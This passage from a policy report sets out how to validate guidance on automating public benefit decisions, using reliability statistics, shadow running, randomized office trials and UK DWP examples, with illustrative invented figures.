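| 1. Legal and content review | Does the guide permit anything unlawful or miss something important? | Lawyers try it on settled cases; claimants, advisers and officials try it on real ones | 30 settled cases; 20 claimants and advisers; 20 officials | No unlawful arrangement gets through; authors answer every objection in writing |
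| 2. Reliability | Do different users choose the same level? | Separate teams rate the same decisions | 200 decisions | The margin of error for kappa lies wholly above 0.6 |
| 3. Retrospective test | Would the guide have prevented past failures without blocking successes? | Raters use disguised files from before launch | 20 failures and 40 successes that the authors did not draw on | Prevents at least 16 failures; warns about at most 12 successes |
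| 4. Experiments | Are the guide's factual assumptions true? | Compare officials, software, and officials advised by software | About 100 wrong proposals, hidden among correct ones | The benefit exceeds the cost even at the low end of the margin of error |
| 5. Shadow running | Does the guide pick out the decisions that software handles well? | Software processes live cases without affecting anyone | 10 kinds of decision, 2,000 cases of each | Where the guide permits full automation, software's errors cost no more than officials' |
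| 6. Live trial | Do offices that use the guide make better decisions? | Assign offices at random to use it or not | 50 offices, 400 audited decisions in each | Lower losses from errors; no outcome or group worse by more than a preset limit |
| 7. Monitoring | Is the guide still right? | Random audits, and repeats of steps 2 and 5 | A fresh sample each quarter | The guide lapses unless it passes again before its expiry date |

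### Checking the law and the content

Lawyers who did not write the guide should test it on decisions where the law is already clear. For example, section 35a in German law does not let software alone refuse a discretionary waiver. If the guide would permit full automation there, its writers have to correct it and test it again on new cases.

*RAI Guidelines* (2023) used a looser and less useful check. It showed 14 AI researchers, engineers, designers and managers excerpts from the EU's AI Act and summaries of international standards, and asked whether a set of guidelines linked to them. People can see a link between a guideline and a law without knowing whether following the guideline would satisfy the law, and these participants were experts in AI. But the study also showed them an existing checklist for comparison. That step is worth copying, because a new guide should have to do better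 than one that agencies could already use.

Claimants and their advisers should go through real cases, including refusals later overturned, and identify questions missing from the guide. A tenant might point out that the letter about the hardship waiver arrived after the deadline for requesting it. The guide's writers don't have to accept every suggestion, but they should publish their reasons for rejecting any. If people disagree about a fact, such as whether tenants read the letters, the writers should find out.

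### Do two teams reach the same answer?

*Inter-rater reliability* is how much more often independent users of the same guide give a case the same rating than they would by chance. Suppose two teams use a draft of the guide to rate 100 kinds of decision and get these results.

| | Team B: may be automated | Team B: official decides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A: may be automated** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
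| **Team A: official decides** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 decisions, which sounds respectable. But each team chose "may be automated" 55 percent of the time, so they would often have agreed even if they had ignored the files and answered at random in those proportions. The expected agreement by chance is

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the teams covered:

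κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39.

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a widely used set of labels that calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", though they admitted that their boundaries were arbitrary. The result is easier to judge by its effect on claimants. For 30 of the 100 kinds of decision, whether an official decides would depend on which team had filled in the form.

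With 100 decisions, the true kappa could be between about 0.21 and 0.58. Even the top of that range is below 0.6, so the draft fails, and no agency should use it to choose a level of automation. It may still be useful as a list of things to consider.

The next step is to find out why the teams disagreed, which requires a record of each team's answer to each question and the facts behind it. Suppose 18 of the 30 disagreements came from the question "Is the harm reversible?", 7 from facts missing from the files, and 5 from different views about how much risk is acceptable. The drafters can replace "reversible" with something measurable, such as whether the office corrects most wrongful refusals before the next rent payment, and add the missing facts to the files. Rewording can't resolve the last five, because someone with the authority to do so has to decide how much risk to accept.

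If the new definition settled all 18 disagreements about reversibility, the teams would agree on 88 decisions and kappa would be about 0.76, with even the low end of its margin of error above 0.6. Showing this would require new teams and new decisions, since the original teams have had practice and may remember their answers.

The choice of decisions affects kappa too. If nearly all of them obviously need an official, two teams could agree on 90 of 100 and have a kappa of only 0.44, because they would agree on most of them by chance. Testers should include plenty of decisions of each kind and publish the raw agreement as well. If the guide has more than two levels, a weighted kappa can count a disagreement between full automation and no automation as worse than one between neighbouring levels.

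Two other teams should rate the same decisions without the guide. If their kappa is also 0.39, the guide has not made choices more consistent.

The people who wrote the guide should not be among the raters. For *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), three of the researchers applied their own 15 draft principles to real AI agents, then reduced the list to 14. They could find principles that overlapped or did not fit, but writers have difficulty noticing where others will misread them because they already know what they meant. A language model could rate hundreds of decisions in an afternoon and show which questions it answers inconsistently. This would help improve a draft, but agreement among runs of one model would not show that officials agree.

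High reliability doesn't make a guide right. Two teams would agree perfectly about a guide that sent every decision to an official. (Kappa could not even be calculated, since chance agreement would also be perfect.)

### Testing the guide's assumptions

The retrospective test comes next because it can be done with documents alone. With only 20 failures, the score will be imprecise, so a pass rules out only glaring gaps in the guide.

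Experiments can then test the assumptions behind the most important recommendations. A recommendation to send all refusals to an official usually rests on the assumption that officials catch enough errors to justify the cost. The invented figures for the housing office show how to turn that assumption into a pass mark. Among 10,000 proposed refusals, 200 are wrong. Reviewing all 10,000 costs £120,000, and a wrongful refusal costs £8,000, so officials have to correct at least 15 of the 200. A wrongful grant costs £800, so they have to correct one more for every ten correct refusals they turn into wrongful grants.

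Officials could easily meet that standard. For proposed grants, where the errors cost a tenth as much, they would have to correct at least 150 of 200, which is much harder.

About 100 wrong proposals are enough to tell whether officials correct a large enough share of them. If they correct 40, the true share is probably between 30 and 50 percent, well above the 7.5 percent needed for refusals and well below the 75 percent needed for grants. But if only 2 percent of proposals are wrong, officials have to read 5,000 claims to see 100 errors. Testers can save time by adding more errors, but officials who keep finding mistakes will probably check more carefully than they do in normal work. It would be safer to slip a few old claims with known answers into the ordinary workload over several months.

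If the guide instead relies on a claim about what the public wants, a survey experiment is the right test.

### Shadow running

*Shadow running* means running a system on real cases without letting its output affect anyone, so that an agency can compare it with the existing process. Officials decide the cases as usual and don't see the system's output. Shadow running still processes people's data, so the agency needs a legal basis, as the Slovak tax administration learned from a court ruling on its risk scores.

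Suppose the housing office processes 2,000 claims this way, and the software and the officials reach different outcomes in 120. Auditors re-examine those 120 without knowing which outcome came from the software and which from the officials. They find that the software was right in 70, the officials were right in 44, and both were wrong in 6.

The software and the officials can make the same mistake, for instance by relying on the same outdated address, so the auditors also check 200 of the 1,880 claims on which both agreed. They find 2 errors, which suggests about 19 among all the agreed claims. Including these, the software got about 69 claims wrong (3.5 percent) and the officials about 95 (4.8 percent). If the auditors had checked only the disagreements, they would have reported error rates of 2.5 and 3.8 percent.

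The software made fewer errors, but it may still fail because its errors may cost more. Suppose the 44 claims that only the software got wrong were 30 wrongful refusals and 14 wrongful grants, and the 70 that only the officials got wrong were 20 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful grants. At the invented costs, the software's errors would cost £251,200 and the officials' £200,000. In that case, the office would do better to keep officials on refusals and consider letting the software issue grants.

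The test described so far covers only one system. To test the guide itself, an agency or group of agencies should shadow-run about ten kinds of decision, five that the guide would automate fully and five that it would leave to an official. If software does equally well on both sets, the guide does not separate decisions by how well software handles them, and its case for keeping an official would have to rest on something else, such as a right to be heard.

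A live trial is needed because shadow running can't show how officials behave once they see the software's proposals, or what tenants do when they receive its letters.

### A live trial of the guidance

In a live trial, some offices use the guide to set their levels of automation and the rest choose as they do now. A random draw should decide which offices get the guide, because the best-managed offices would probably be the ones to volunteer, and their good results could be due to their managers. If every office has to adopt the guide eventually, they can start in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The trial can include only arrangements that passed the legal review.

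The number of offices matters much more than the number of claims. Decisions in one office tend to resemble each other because the same staff, software and managers produce them. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of audited decisions per office and ρ measures how alike decisions within an office are. If ρ is 0.01, a trial with 50 offices and 400 audited decisions in each has a design effect of about 5. Its 20,000 decisions give as much information as about 4,000 unrelated ones, which is enough to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 6 to 4 percent. Ten offices with 2,000 audited decisions each would also supply 20,000, but those would be worth only about 950.

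The trial would also be wasted if the guide hardly changed what offices do. If it changed the level of automation for only a quarter of decisions, the error rate in that quarter would have to fall by 8 percentage points for the overall rate to fall by 2. Before the draw, every office should write down which level it would choose without the guide. The researchers can then concentrate their audits on the kinds of decision for which the guide recommends a different level.

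No single outcome is enough to judge the guide, because each can improve for a bad reason.

| Outcome | What to count | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Errors found when auditors recheck a random sample, with refusals and grants counted separately | Counting only complaints misses errors that nobody noticed |
| Successful appeals | Overturned decisions as a share of all decisions | A fall may mean that appealing has become harder |
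| People who give up | Unfinished claims, and wrongful refusals that nobody appealed | Records may omit people who left before submitting a form |
| Delay | Days until the correct payment arrives, including for the slowest tenth of claims | A fast average can hide a long queue for difficult claims |
| Cost | Spending on staff, software, appeals and corrections, plus losses to claimants | The agency's budget leaves out a tenant's eviction |
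| Differences between groups | All of the above by disability, first language and other relevant characteristics | Small groups can suffer without changing the average |

The measure in the last row needs its own sample. If auditors check 1,000 decisions about disabled tenants under each arrangement and about 5 percent are wrong, the margin of error for the difference is about 2 percentage points. It is wider still because decisions from the same office tend to be similar, so the trial could miss a serious rise in errors. Auditors should check extra claims from groups like this, and the researchers should set a limit on acceptable harm and make sure the trial is large enough to detect harm above it.

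The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (October 2026) tells UK officials to write a test plan and use the evidence to decide whether to continue, change, pause, expand or stop. An agency should write down before the test which results would lead to each choice. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for a system will be inclined to read a mixed result as a reason to continue.

### What a UK test of one system can show

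The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses Targeted Case Reviews to check that people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, are getting the correct amount, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. An incorrect case may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. In December 2024, a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). By November 2026, however, DWP was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

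A well-designed test of this kind can show whether the model selects claims for review better than the existing method. Suppose reviewers find mistakes in 300 of 1,000 claims that the model picked and in 200 of 1,000 that staff picked. The model is then better at finding incorrect claims, provided the reviewers did not know how each claim had been picked. DWP would also need to review some claims chosen at random, to learn how many mistakes both methods miss and whose claims contain them. The model would still have put 700 people with correct claims through a review, and the test should record whether any of them lost money or gave up their claim.

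The test can't show whether staff should make all the decisions, because they do so throughout and there is no other arrangement to compare. It also doesn't show whether a guide that recommends this arrangement would be reliable for disability benefits or parking permits. However many claims the model examines, the test covers one system at one level of automation, so it is only one case for judging the guide. It could still be useful if somebody applied the guide before the test and recorded the prediction. For example, somebody using the guide might rate the model as low-risk because selecting a claim for review is not a decision about benefit. If many people with correct claims then lost money during reviews, that rating would be wrong.

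Outsiders also need results they can check. In October 2026, an MP asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age, sex or disability. DWP replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This reply is consistent with testing a model for Targeted Case Reviews, since a check for accuracy need not be a fraud investigation. But a trial meant to inform guidance should publish figures for every use of a model that can start a check on someone.

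DWP has released more about an older model, which flags risky requests for Universal Credit advances (early payments that claimants later repay). Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025) records that this was DWP's only machine-learning model in live service at scale in July 2025, when DWP published a fairness assessment of it. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff reviewed and rejected. That is at most about £700 per rejection.

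Those figures show that the model led to rejections, but some of the rejected requests may have been genuine. Auditors would have to recheck a sample to find out. Learning how much the model added would also require estimating how many of the 7,000 requests staff would have caught without it.

### Monitoring and an expiry date

A guide that passes its tests can still go out of date. The agency responsible for it should set an expiry date, after which no new system may rely on the guide until it passes the tests again. Systems already running should continue under audit until somebody reassesses them, since switching off a benefit system overnight could do more harm than running it under an old guide.

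Canada's experience suggests that six months is too short an interval between full reviews. Two years seems reasonable for legal questions, definitions and duties. Any statement about what software can or can't do should expire sooner, perhaps after six months, because it depends on the models available when somebody tested it. The agency can recheck such statements without reviewing the whole guide.

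*What Should I Do?* (2026) tested whether its guidelines for using AI in software engineering still held after a year by surveying a new sample of developers. The sample included staff at the drug company Pfizer as well as at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, to check whether the advice held outside the technology industry. The paper kept all of the guidelines. The survey relied on developers' own reports, so it is weaker evidence than an audit of their work would be, but a government could easily copy the delay and the new sample.

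### Cost, small bodies and fast-changing AI

This sequence would be far too expensive for most agencies to carry out alone, but many agencies can use the same guide and share the cost of testing it. If the tests cost £1.2 million and 300 councils rely on the results, each council's share is £4,000, half the hypothetical cost of one wrongful refusal. Even that is worth spending only if the tests can change what agencies do, so testers should drop any step whose result wouldn't change the guide.

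The amount of validation should also depend on how much harm the guidance could do. For guidance that covers only parking permits, a legal review, a small reliability test and regular audits are probably enough. Guidance on housing benefit should at least go through shadow running, and guidance on taking children into care needs every validation step. The number of people affected matters as well as the harm to each, since wrongly charging a million people £20 each takes £20 million from them.

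More money wouldn't give small bodies enough errors to learn from. A municipality that handles 200 claims a year and gets 2 percent of them wrong has only about four errors a year. It should use the results of shared tests and check whether its own cases differ from those tested. For example, it could run 60 old claims through the software and have an official examine the results. If none contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 5 percent. This check isn't precise enough to choose between levels of automation, but it should expose a basic fault, such as the software failing to read the address register properly.

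The objection that AI changes faster than trials can be completed is partly right. In Agarwal and colleagues' calculations, using a model from 2026 removed most of the benefit of sending uncertain cases to people. A two-year trial might find that officials judge hardship better than a particular model, but that finding could be out of date by the time the trial ended.

Much of a guide doesn't depend on which model an agency uses. For example, the model doesn't affect whether two teams understand "reversible" in the same way, or how long a tenant has before an eviction. For the parts that do depend on the model, a guide should recommend a procedure instead of a fixed answer. The agency would measure the current error rates and have an official review a case when that is worth the cost. A trial can test whether offices that follow this procedure make better decisions, even if they change models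 halfway through. The agency can also keep several thousand audited claims hidden from suppliers, so that nobody can tune a system to them, and run each new model on them within days. Measuring how officials respond to the new model will take longer.

Agencies can't postpone every decision until the tests are finished. They already choose levels of automation, often with no guide or an untested one, so refusing to use a promising draft would not make those choices safer. After the legal review and the reliability test, an agency could adopt a guide provisionally for a year. During that year, it should fully automate only decisions it can correct before they do serious harm, and audit a random sample of them.

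Provisional use could become permanent because nobody finishes the remaining tests. The expiry date helps only if someone outside the project has the power to enforce it. An agency that wants another year should have to publish what it has learned from the audits so far and say which test it will complete next.
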